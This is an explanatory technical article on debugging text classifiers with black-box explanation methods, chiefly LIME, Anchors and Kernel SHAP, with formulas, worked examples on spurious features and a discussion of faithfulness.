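# LIME, Anchors and other black-box explanations as tools for debugging text classifiers

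## What does it mean to debug a text classifier with explanations?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, praise and complaint, or several hundred accident codes. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Anchors are two methods for explaining a single prediction. Both run the classifier on altered copies of the text and report which words mattered. Neither needs access to the classifier's internals, so developers can apply them to almost any classifier, often to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures.

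A text classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, which is also how Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) define it formally in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Usually the numbers add up to 1 and serve as probabilities, and the class with the highest number is the prediction. In a film-review example from *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), the classifier gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 for the correct class, negative, so it wrongly predicts positive.

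The simplest design, bag-of-words, represents a text by how often each vocabulary word occurs in it and ignores word order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) adjusts those counts so that words found in fewer documents count for more. A simple model, often logistic regression, takes either representation, gives each word a weight and adds up the results. A fine-tuned transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa is a neural network that its makers first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and a developer then trained further on labelled examples of the task. It represents each word according to the words around it, which helps accuracy but means there is no list of word weights to look up.

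A text classifier can have a bug even when its code runs exactly as its programmers intended. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that causes wrong predictions or teaches the model associations that lead to errors. The paper counts fixing the bug as part of debugging, while other researchers stop after finding the cause.

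### Why held-out accuracy can hide a fault

The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside some labelled texts before training and measure its accuracy on them afterwards. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but it misses problems common to both sets of texts. Because both sets come from the same collection, they share nearly everything, including their sources, authors and labellers. A word that predicts the label by accident in the training texts therefore also predicts it in the held-out texts, so the accuracy score doesn't show whether the model relies on that word.

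In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) produced this situation on purpose. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other; in the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests (ensembles of decision trees) until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A developer could not tell from the validation accuracy which of the two to deploy. The effect also occurs without artificial features. A newsgroup classifier in the same paper scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

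Held-out accuracy can also favour the wrong model. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created a misleading link between text and label in book reviews, news articles and film plots. They did this in three ways. In the first, they inserted a token that matched the label in 70% of cases in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they selected the data so that texts in which the feature and the label agreed were over-represented. The final test set reversed the link completely. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises features whose relation to the label varies between the two halves. Ordinary training scored higher on held-out data in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but lower in all nine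 after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the worse classifier every time, although few deployments would reverse a correlation so thoroughly, so the size of the losses means little outside the experiment.

### Kinds of fault

Some faults come from leaked information, a clue in the training data that will be missing when the classifier is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict. In text, the clue could be a department's stamp on a complaint letter, when the classifier has to predict which department should handle it.

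Dataset shift means that the texts a classifier is used on differ from the texts it was trained on. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may have learned to treat "unpredictable" as praise, and then someone applies it to car reviews.

Annotation habits are patterns that people unintentionally introduce when they write or label data. The standard example comes from natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", meaning that the odds of a pair being labeled "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word is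 present as when it is absent.

Classifiers also mishandle some constructions. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found a sentiment classifier misled by "enjoying" in a review whose writer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this", and by "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Negation is the clearest example. A linear bag-of-words classifier adds one fixed weight for "not" and another for "bad", so it cannot represent "not" reversing the meaning of "bad", but a neural network can. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, applied LIME to a recurrent network's prediction for "This is not bad.", both "not" and "bad" received positive weight, because only the combination made the prediction positive.

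A developer who scans explanations for irrelevant words will miss faults of this last kind. A sentiment classifier ought to use words like "enjoying", so the developer has to read the word in its sentence to see the error.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is a property of the text that correlates with a label in the data but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the trained classifier relies on. Counting words in the dataset can reveal spurious features, but the classifier may not rely on all of them, so only experiments on the classifier can establish which ones are shortcuts.

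Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers use the patterns that correlate with labels in a dataset. A language model proposed surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, and statistical tests on MNLI left ten that were reliably associated with a label. Another language model then made counterfactual edits, changing each text as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. If the probability of the associated label fell by a clear margin across many of these edits, the classifier was using the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never" alone.

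The edits often removed several patterns at once, so, as the authors acknowledge, the measured drop is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes. This weakens the estimates of each pattern's effect more than it weakens the negative results. If removing a pattern, possibly along with others, does not change the prediction, there is little reason to think the classifier needed that pattern for those texts.

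### Why debugging needs faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. An explanation can have both qualities when the classifier works as intended, but they conflict when the classifier is faulty. Suppose a classifier sorts legal disputes by the name of the law firm in the header. A faithful explanation would highlight the firm's name and look absurd. A merely plausible one would highlight "breach" and "damages", and the developer would miss the fault. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) raises the same concern about real legal systems, where an unfaithful explanation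 can give an impression of principled reasoning while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns.

When a classifier is wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should look wrong too. But an explanation that looks wrong may mean either that the classifier uses an odd word or that the explanation method has failed, and nobody can tell which by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

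Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although every highlight was meaningless. Erasure is a more direct check. It deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes, or the lowest-ranked words to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass such checks on every input, since an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. That seems the right standard for debugging, where an explanation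 only has to be good enough to suggest the next experiment.

### Deleting one word at a time

LIME and Anchors are black-box, local and post-hoc explanation methods. A black-box, or model-agnostic, method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A local method explains one prediction, whereas a global one describes the model as a whole. A post-hoc method is applied after the classifier has been trained. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in their paper on model-agnostic methods that a developer can replace one classifier with another, or compare two of very different design, and still read the same kind of explanation. However, a local explanation of one text is a poor guide to the next, because a flexible model may use the same word differently in different contexts. Madsen and colleagues also report a standing criticism that methods like these can give false explanations of models that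 were not designed to be explainable.

The simplest method of this type deletes one word and watches the score. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class. The importance of a word *w* in a text *x* is then

importance(*w*) = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *w*).

A large positive value means that the word supported the prediction, a negative value means that it counted against it, and a value near zero means that removing the word made little or no difference. A text of 20 words needs 21 queries. The method is still in use. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, applies this formula to a classifier of written narratives, but only for exploratory purposes.

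Li and colleagues scored each deletion against the correct label instead of the predicted one, so the method can be used to find errors. Removing the words with the most negative scores helps the classifier most. The word "skip", from the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", was near the top of their list. But someone has to supply the correct label first.

Deleting one word at a time can miss important words when either of two words would be enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a spam filter flags any message containing "free" or "winner", and a message contains both. The filter still flags the message if either word is deleted, because the other remains. Both words therefore score zero, although they are the only reason the message was flagged, and a developer would conclude that the filter relies on neither. This situation is not unusual, since a hostile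 review rarely contains just one hostile word. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested a procedure that removes features one by one. It did badly on decision trees, where changing a single feature often leaves the prediction unchanged.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko work through the same problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. When both values are masked, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, three of the four possible combinations are true, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. The two values play identical parts, so each should get half of the 1/4 gain, or 1/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get this figure by considering every subset of the features and dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.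 A text of *n* words has 2 to the power *n* subsets, which is more than a million for 20 words, so practical methods query the classifier on a sample of altered texts, with several words missing at once.

### The debugging loop

An explanation can lead the developer to suspect a fault, but the developer still needs to test that suspicion. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this research area explanation-based human debugging. In the cycle they describe, people inspect explanations and give feedback, and the developer updates the model. It is therefore safer to add an explicit test before and after the repair, so that the developer inspects explanations, forms a hypothesis, tests it on new inputs, repairs the classifier and tests again.

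Suppose several explanations of the inference classifier's wrong predictions give the word "never" a large weight towards "contradiction". The hypothesis should be specific enough to fail, such as that "never" raises the probability of "contradiction" even when the premise supports the hypothesis sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava begin with a quick check on labelled data. They take texts that contain the suspected pattern but have a different label from the one associated with it, and check whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. A higher rate is suggestive, but something else in the texts might cause it, so the next step is to test counterfactual edits. If removing "never" while keeping the correct label leaves the score unchanged, that is evidence against the hypothesis, even if the original explanations gave the word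 a large weight.

Repair can mean changing the model's parameters, the training data or the training procedure. Changing the data is possible for any classifier that the developer can retrain. None of these is certain to succeed. In *UNMASK*, the best repair of BERT raised accuracy by 12.58 points, to 64.99%, on HANS, a test set designed to expose models that infer implication from shared words. It lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI data by at most 1.2 points. Another repair, which erased the suspect features from the model's internal representation, lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and brought no useful gain in robustness.

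The second round of testing also needs inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The original held-out set is unsuitable because the shortcut gives correct answers there, so removing it may well lower the score.

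## How does LIME decide which words mattered?

Deleting one word at a time fails on the spam filter that flags any message containing "free" or "winner". LIME avoids this problem by deleting several words at once. A message with both words has four versions: the original, one with only "free", one with only "winner" and one with neither. The filter scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0, and fitting a linear model to those scores gives each word a weight of 0.5. For a text of any length, LIME deletes random groups of words, runs the classifier on what remains and fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the scores. The surrogate's coefficients are the word weights that the developer sees.

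### Masks and queries

LIME first lists the distinct words in the text. It then describes each altered copy with a mask, a row of numbers with a 1 for each word the copy keeps and a 0 for each word removed. The original text's mask is all ones. The classifier does not use the masks and may represent text quite differently. For example, one classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiments averaged word embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent words. LIME could still explain it in terms of words because the surrogate needs only the masks and the classifier's outputs.

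To make each altered copy of a text, LIME chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and removes every occurrence of each. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes this procedure, based on the code as of October 2020. On average, LIME deletes about half of the distinct words, so many copies are hardly readable. In the tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a separate implementation of LIME, one altered copy of a post about kidney stones starts "As my kidney" and continues mostly as stray words and punctuation.

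By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one. According to the package's documentation, developers should turn this setting off only if the classifier uses word order in some way, as fine-tuned transformers do. LIME then handles each position separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder, so "not" can have one weight early in a review and another near the end.

The classifier then returns its probabilities for every copy. LIME explains one class at a time. With two classes, each word's weight for one class is its weight for the other with the sign reversed.

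### The formula

Let *x* be the original text, *z* an altered copy, *z*′ the mask of that copy and *f*(*z*) the probability that the classifier gives it for the class in question. For a text of *n* distinct words the surrogate is

*g*(*z*′) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁′ + *w*₂*z*₂′ + … + *wₙzₙ*′.

The intercept *w*₀ is the surrogate's output for an empty text, and each of the other coefficients is the amount that one word adds. A classifier may be far too complicated for a formula like this to match it on all texts. LIME only needs a match near *x*, so it gives similar copies more say in the fit. The proximity weight of a copy is

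π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²),

where *D* is a measure of distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The loss adds up the surrogate's squared errors over all the copies, each multiplied by its proximity weight:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

The explanation is the surrogate that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more, which amounts to a limit on the length of the explanation.

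For text, *D* is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The code measures it between the masks. If a copy keeps a share *k* of the distinct words, its distance from the original is 1 − √*k*, so the proximity weight depends only on how many words are gone, whether the copy lost "the" or the one word that carries the meaning. With the default width, the weight is 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one missing half and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths. The explanation is therefore "local" only in a fairly loose sense, since a copy with half its words gone still counts about half as much as a nearly intact one.

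### Choosing which words to show

Finding the best set of *K* words exactly would mean trying every set, and a text of 30 distinct words has about 30 million sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used an approximation, K-Lasso. Lasso is least squares with an added penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes the penalty step by step, letting more words into the model, until it has *K* of them. It then refits those words by weighted least squares, without the penalty, to get their final weights.

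The current code uses Lasso to choose the words only if the developer asks for it. Otherwise, for explanations of up to six words, it uses forward selection, which starts from an empty model and adds one word at a time. For longer explanations, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights, positive or negative. It then fits the chosen words with ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the weights slightly by penalising their squares. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 copies of a text that has a few dozen distinct words. It can matter when a developer uses fewer copies to save queries.

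| Setting | 2016 paper | Default in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of altered copies | 5,000 in a timing example, 15,000 in the simulated experiments | 5,000 |
| Distance for text | Cosine | Cosine, multiplied by 100 |
| Proximity weight | exp(−*D*²/σ²) | exp(−*D*²/2σ²) |
| Kernel width | No fixed value | 25, equivalent to 0.25 before the multiplication |
| Words in the explanation | 10 in the simulated experiments | 10 |
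| Choice of words | Lasso | Forward selection for up to 6 words, otherwise largest weights |
| Final fit | Weighted least squares | Weighted ridge regression |

The number of copies largely determines how long an explanation takes. In the 2016 timing example, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

The kernel width is harder to choose. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do it, and in one of their tests the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as the width grew. According to the eli5 documentation, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Two LIME explanations are therefore comparable only if their settings match.

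### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into Atheism and Christianity, and the text to explain is "posting about faith". The classifier's score for Atheism is 0.9 whenever "posting" is present. If "posting" is absent, the score is 0.1 with "faith" and 0.3 without it. The word "about" has no effect.

Three words have only eight possible masks, so we can try them all. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight every mask equally and use all three words in the surrogate. A word's least-squares weight is then the average score of the four copies that contain it minus the average score of the four that don't.

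- For "posting" the averages are 0.9 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.7.
- For "faith" they are 0.5 and 0.6, so its weight is −0.1.
- For "about" both are 0.55, so its weight is 0.

The intercept is 0.25, which makes the surrogate's average over the eight masks equal to the classifier's, 0.55.

| Words kept | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| posting, about, faith | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| posting, faith | 0.9 | 0.85 |
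| posting, about | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| posting | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| about, faith | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| faith | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| about | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The explanation correctly shows that the classifier relies far more on "posting", a word that has nothing to do with atheism, than on the other words. But the surrogate is off by 0.05 on every copy. For example, it gives the full text 0.85, while the classifier gives it 0.9. The error arises because the effect of "faith" depends on whether "posting" is present, and a sum of separate word weights cannot express that.

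The same limitation explains the weight of "faith". Deleting that word alone changes nothing, because the score stays at 0.9 as long as "posting" is present. The weight of −0.1 averages two effects on the Atheism score, zero when "posting" is present and −0.2 when it is absent. It therefore reflects a real effect in texts without "posting", but a developer who used it to predict the result of deleting "faith" from this text would wrongly expect the score to rise by 0.1.

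The actual program treats the eight masks unequally. It first draws the number of words to delete, so with three words a third of all copies are empty, while each mask that keeps one or two words accounts for a ninth. The proximity weights then reduce the influence of the empty copies to almost nothing. A copy missing one word has a weight of 0.76, and a copy missing two has a weight of 0.24. The random copies never include the original text. The code adds it once, but a single row among 5,000 has little influence.

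With these proportions, a very large sample and no ridge penalty, the weights become roughly 0.72 for "posting", −0.08 for "faith" and −0.04 for "about". The word "about" gets a weight even though the classifier ignores it, because every random copy that keeps it has lost at least one of the other words. Its presence is therefore correlated with their absence, and some of the surrogate's error on "posting" and "faith" ends up in the weight for "about". The effect is small, and a three-word text exaggerates it, but a small weight in a LIME explanation is still weak evidence that the classifier uses the word at all.

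### Kernel SHAP

LIME's proximity weights are a reasonable guess with no deeper justification. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked which weights would give the explanation three desirable properties. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to reproduce the classifier's score for the original text exactly. Consistency requires that a word's weight not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words. The third property is that a feature absent from the original text gets no weight. Only one additive explanation satisfies all three, and its weights are the Shapley values, the same division of credit that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used.

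The Shapley value of word *i* in a text of *n* words is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set and *f*(*S*) is the classifier's score for a text containing only those words. Put differently, the words enter an empty text one by one in a random order, and the Shapley value is the average change in the score when word *i* arrives.

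Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression gives exactly these values if it has no complexity penalty and weights a mask that keeps *s* of the *n* words by

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)],

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The method is called Kernel SHAP, after SHapley Additive exPlanations. The formula divides by zero for the full text and the empty one, so their weights are infinite. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* explains, Kernel SHAP treats these two masks as hard constraints. The intercept must equal the classifier's score for the empty text, and the intercept plus all the word weights must equal its score for the full text.

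For "posting about faith", the formula gives each of the six other masks a weight of 1/3. The constraints set the intercept at 0.3 and make the word weights add up to 0.6. Least squares on the six masks then gives 0.7 for "posting", −0.1 for "faith" and 0 for "about". These word weights are the same as with eight equal masks, but the intercept was 0.25 there. The higher intercept makes the surrogate match the classifier's 0.9 for the full text exactly, but it fits some other masks less well. The surrogate gives 1.0 for "posting" alone, where the classifier gives 0.9, and 0.2 for "faith" alone, where the classifier gives 0.1. The weight of "faith" is also still misleading, because any method that gives a word a single number has to average over the situations in which the word occurs.

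The word weights agree here because only two words interact. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when all three words of a text are present and 0 otherwise. Weighting all eight masks equally gives each word a weight of 0.25, with an intercept of −0.25, so the surrogate scores the full text at only 0.5. Kernel SHAP gives each word a weight of 1/3 and scores the full text correctly at 1. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) observes more generally that different ways of weighting the masks lead to different known formulas for dividing credit.

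LIME's usual weighting also differs from the Shapley weighting in that it falls as a copy loses more words. The Shapley weighting is symmetrical, so a copy that keeps just one word counts as much as a copy that loses just one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weighting significantly affects how the two methods divide non-linear effects between features.

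Local accuracy means that the word weights, added to the classifier's score for an empty text, equal its score for the full text, which is convenient when comparing explanations. But this makes the whole explanation depend on the score for an empty text, an input that may not have appeared in the classifier's training data. For texts of ordinary length, Kernel SHAP also has to work from a sample of the masks, as LIME does, so its weights are estimates of the Shapley values.

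### What theory establishes about LIME on text

LIME was introduced without a proof that its weights would be sensible even for simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau supplied part of one by showing that, as the number of copies grows, the weights settle around fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the settings. Their analysis covers the default procedure for text, except for the step that selects *K* words.

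The proof doesn't give a practical number of copies. At the default kernel width, it requires a number with more than 69 digits. Far fewer were enough in the paper's experiments on Yelp reviews of a few dozen distinct words, where the explanations from 100 runs with 5,000 copies each stayed close to the predicted values. With only 50 copies, the explanations varied greatly.

LIME's explanation of a sum of classifiers is the sum of its explanations of each classifier, apart from sampling noise. The word weights for a random forest are therefore the average of the weights for its individual trees.

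For simple rules, LIME gives the weights a developer would hope for. If the classifier returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0. If the classifier returns 1 only when several words are all present, each of those words gets a smaller weight. For long texts and a wide kernel, the weight of each required word exceeds the weights of the other words by approximately 0.5 when the rule requires two words and 0.3 when it requires three. A fault that depends on a combination of words will therefore look weaker in the explanation than a fault that depends on one word, even if both completely determine the prediction.

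Their best-known result concerns a linear model on TF-IDF values, with one coefficient per word. The LIME weight of a word is then approximately

1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value of the word in the original text.

For example, a word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 gets a weight of about 0.82, which is about 1.37 times the product of the two. Because this factor is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words in the same order as their contributions to the model's score.

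The factor comes from how TF-IDF values change when words are deleted. In this analysis the values form a vector whose length is always 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. In copies that keep a given word, the deleted words made up about a third of the squared length on average, so that word's value rises by a factor of about 1/√(1 − 1/3), or 1.22. In copies that keep two given words, the deleted share is about a quarter and the factor is 1.15. The regression combines them as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, which is 1.36. Without the rescaling, both factors and the result would be 1.

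The derivation assumes a very large number of copies, an infinitely wide kernel (so that all copies count equally), many distinct words, and no single word that makes up much of the vector's length. It also ignores the ridge penalty. In the experiments, the formula matched LIME well at the default kernel width, even though that width is far from infinite. It was less accurate when the kernel was a fifth of the default width.

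The result also applies only to models whose output is the weighted sum itself. Logistic regression passes that sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and LIME normally explains the probability. The curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so the match with the coefficients may be worse there. The theory is even less informative about transformers, which are not linear in the words.

Mardaoui and Garreau also could not prove that LIME gives a weight of zero to a word the classifier ignores. A proof exists for LIME on tabular data, but the weight of "about" in the worked example shows that the claim is not true in general for text.

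### Testing LIME on classifiers with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested LIME experimentally in 2016. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words. The words these models used can be read directly from the models. LIME produced ten-word explanations from 15,000 altered copies of each review, and on average these contained more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

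This was an encouraging early result, but the test was easy in some respects. It measured recall, the share of the right words that LIME found, which does not penalize wrong words. If a decision tree used four words, LIME could list all four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The test also did not check the size or sign of the weights. Both models worked on bags of words, which is also how LIME represents a text, so the surrogate used the same kind of features as the models it was explaining.

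### Checking the fit for one prediction

For most classifiers nobody knows the right answer, but we can still check how well the surrogate imitates the classifier on the altered copies. For this check, the LIME package returns *R*² (the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate accounts for) and the surrogate's score for the original text. In the worked example with equal masks, *R*² is 0.98 and the surrogate's score is 0.85. Although the fit is very good, the weight of "faith" is still a poor guide to what deleting the word would do.

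The eli5 tutorial uses a slightly different surrogate from the usual one, a logistic regression on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. To measure the fit, it checks how often the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class on a separate set of altered copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares their probabilities and is 0 for a perfect match.

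The first classifier in the tutorial sorts newsgroup posts into four groups, and it gives the post about kidney stones a 0.995 probability of belonging to the medicine group. Agreement between the classifier and the surrogate is 0.99, and the divergence between them is 0.02. Deleting six of the highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones" and "medication", lowers the probability of medicine to 0.376, so the classifier relied on at least some of them.

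Another classifier in the tutorial, a deliberately absurd one, chooses medicine if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation picks out "medication" but misses the rule about length, because the surrogate can't represent it. Here the problem shows up in the measures, with agreement down to 0.79 and the divergence up to 0.33. Adding odd and even length to the surrogate's features raises agreement to 1.0, but someone has to suspect that length matters first.

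The measures can also fail to reveal a wrong explanation. A third classifier uses fragments of four or five characters instead of words. The surrogate agrees with it 92% of the time, and the divergence is 0.02, as low as in the first case, yet the word-based explanation differs from the true one, which eli5 can read directly from this classifier. The copies differ from the original only by whole words, so they don't show the effect of changing part of a word. Deleting single characters instead shows that only the first part of "medication" matters, but the result is noisy. Even with 50,000 copies, agreement reaches only 86%, and explaining that one post takes longer than training the classifier did.

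## How does Anchors find words that settle a prediction?

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's list of word weights with a rule that gives a set of words sufficient to decide the prediction. As long as those words are in the text, the classifier almost always gives the same prediction, whatever happens to the other words. A LIME weight doesn't show whether a word is sufficient, because it averages the word's effect over many altered copies of the text.

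LIME's trouble with words like "not" was part of the motivation for Anchors. In a sentence with "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which a reader might wrongly expect to hold in a sentence with "not good". Anchors returns "not" and "bad" together as the rule for a positive prediction, and "not" and "good" as the rule for a negative one.

### Anchor, precision and coverage

Let *x* be the original text, *A* a set of words from it and *c*(*z*) the class that the classifier predicts for an altered copy *z*. LIME works with probabilities, but Anchors uses only the predicted class. The precision of *A* is

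prec(*A*) = P(*c*(*z*) = *c*(*x*)), where *z* is a random copy that keeps every word in *A*.

The set is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which is 0.95 in the paper. By this definition the whole text is always an anchor, since nothing is left to change, but a rule that long is useless. Anchors therefore prefers the set with the highest coverage:

cov(*A*) = P(*z* contains every word in *A*), where *z* is a random copy with no words held fixed.

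The program can only estimate precision from a sample of copies, so it requires prec(*A*) ≥ τ to hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The paper sets δ to 0.05.

In the earlier newsgroup post, "posting about faith", the classifier's score for Atheism is above 0.5 whenever "posting" is present and below 0.5 whenever it is absent. Suppose each word outside the rule stays in a copy with probability 1/2.

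| Words held fixed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none (the empty rule) | 0.5 | 1 |
| faith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| about | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| posting | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| about, faith | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| posting, faith | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| posting, about | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| posting, about, faith | 1.0 | 0.125 |

Four rules pass the threshold, and "posting" alone has the highest coverage of the four, so it is the anchor.

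### The search

Even a short text has too many possible anchors to test them all, so the program builds rules one word at a time. It starts from the empty rule and forms a candidate for each word it could add. It then estimates which candidates have the highest precision, and every copy it checks requires a query to the classifier. Giving each candidate the same number of copies would waste queries, because a few copies are enough to show that "posting", at 1.0, has higher precision than "faith", at 0.5, but telling 0.93 from 0.94 takes a great many.

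Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and the program plays it by generating one copy that contains the candidate's words and classifying that copy. The play scores 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues used an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At every step it picks the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and the strongest rival, which is the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. It draws one more copy for each and updates the bounds. It stops once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. With probability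 at least 1 − δ, the leader's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

The best candidate may still not be precise enough to be an anchor. If 0.95 lies between its two bounds, the program keeps drawing copies until either the lower bound rises above 0.95 and the candidate is an anchor, or the upper bound falls below 0.95 and it isn't. A rule with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would have just under a 5% chance of keeping the prediction in 59 copies in a row. So even "posting", which never fails, needs roughly 60 queries, and somewhat more in practice because the algorithm's bounds are more conservative than this estimate.

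Anchors uses beam search. In each round it keeps the ten best candidates, because if it kept only one, it could never undo a poor early choice. It then extends each candidate by every remaining word. Adding a word can't raise coverage, so once the program has found an anchor, it discards any candidate whose coverage isn't higher than the anchor's. The search ends when no candidates remain. In the example it ends after one round, because "posting" is an anchor with a coverage of 0.5 and every two-word rule has a coverage of 0.25.

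Each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate. The paper did not determine how sensitive the anchors are to ε, δ and the number of candidates kept.

### What a developer learns from an anchor

LIME's weights for "posting about faith" show that "posting" matters most, but not whether the other words could outweigh it. The anchor shows that they can't, at least in the copies tested. It also gives the developer a claim that is easy to refute, since a single devout post that contains "posting" but is classified as Christianity would be a counterexample.

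The rule also specifies which texts it covers, so if a new post doesn't contain "posting", the anchor doesn't apply to it. LIME doesn't specify which other texts its weights cover, so the developer has to guess how similar a text must be for them to hold.

In one of the paper's examples, a system that answers questions about photographs correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the word "What". One altered question was "What floor is featured in this picture?", and the system still answered "dog". A list of weights might have ranked "What" first without showing that the rest of the question hardly mattered.

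Anchors can miss effects that LIME finds, because it uses only the predicted class and ignores any change in the score that doesn't change that class. For example, when "posting" is absent, "faith" lowers the Atheism score, but the prediction is Christianity with or without "faith", so this has no effect on any rule's precision.

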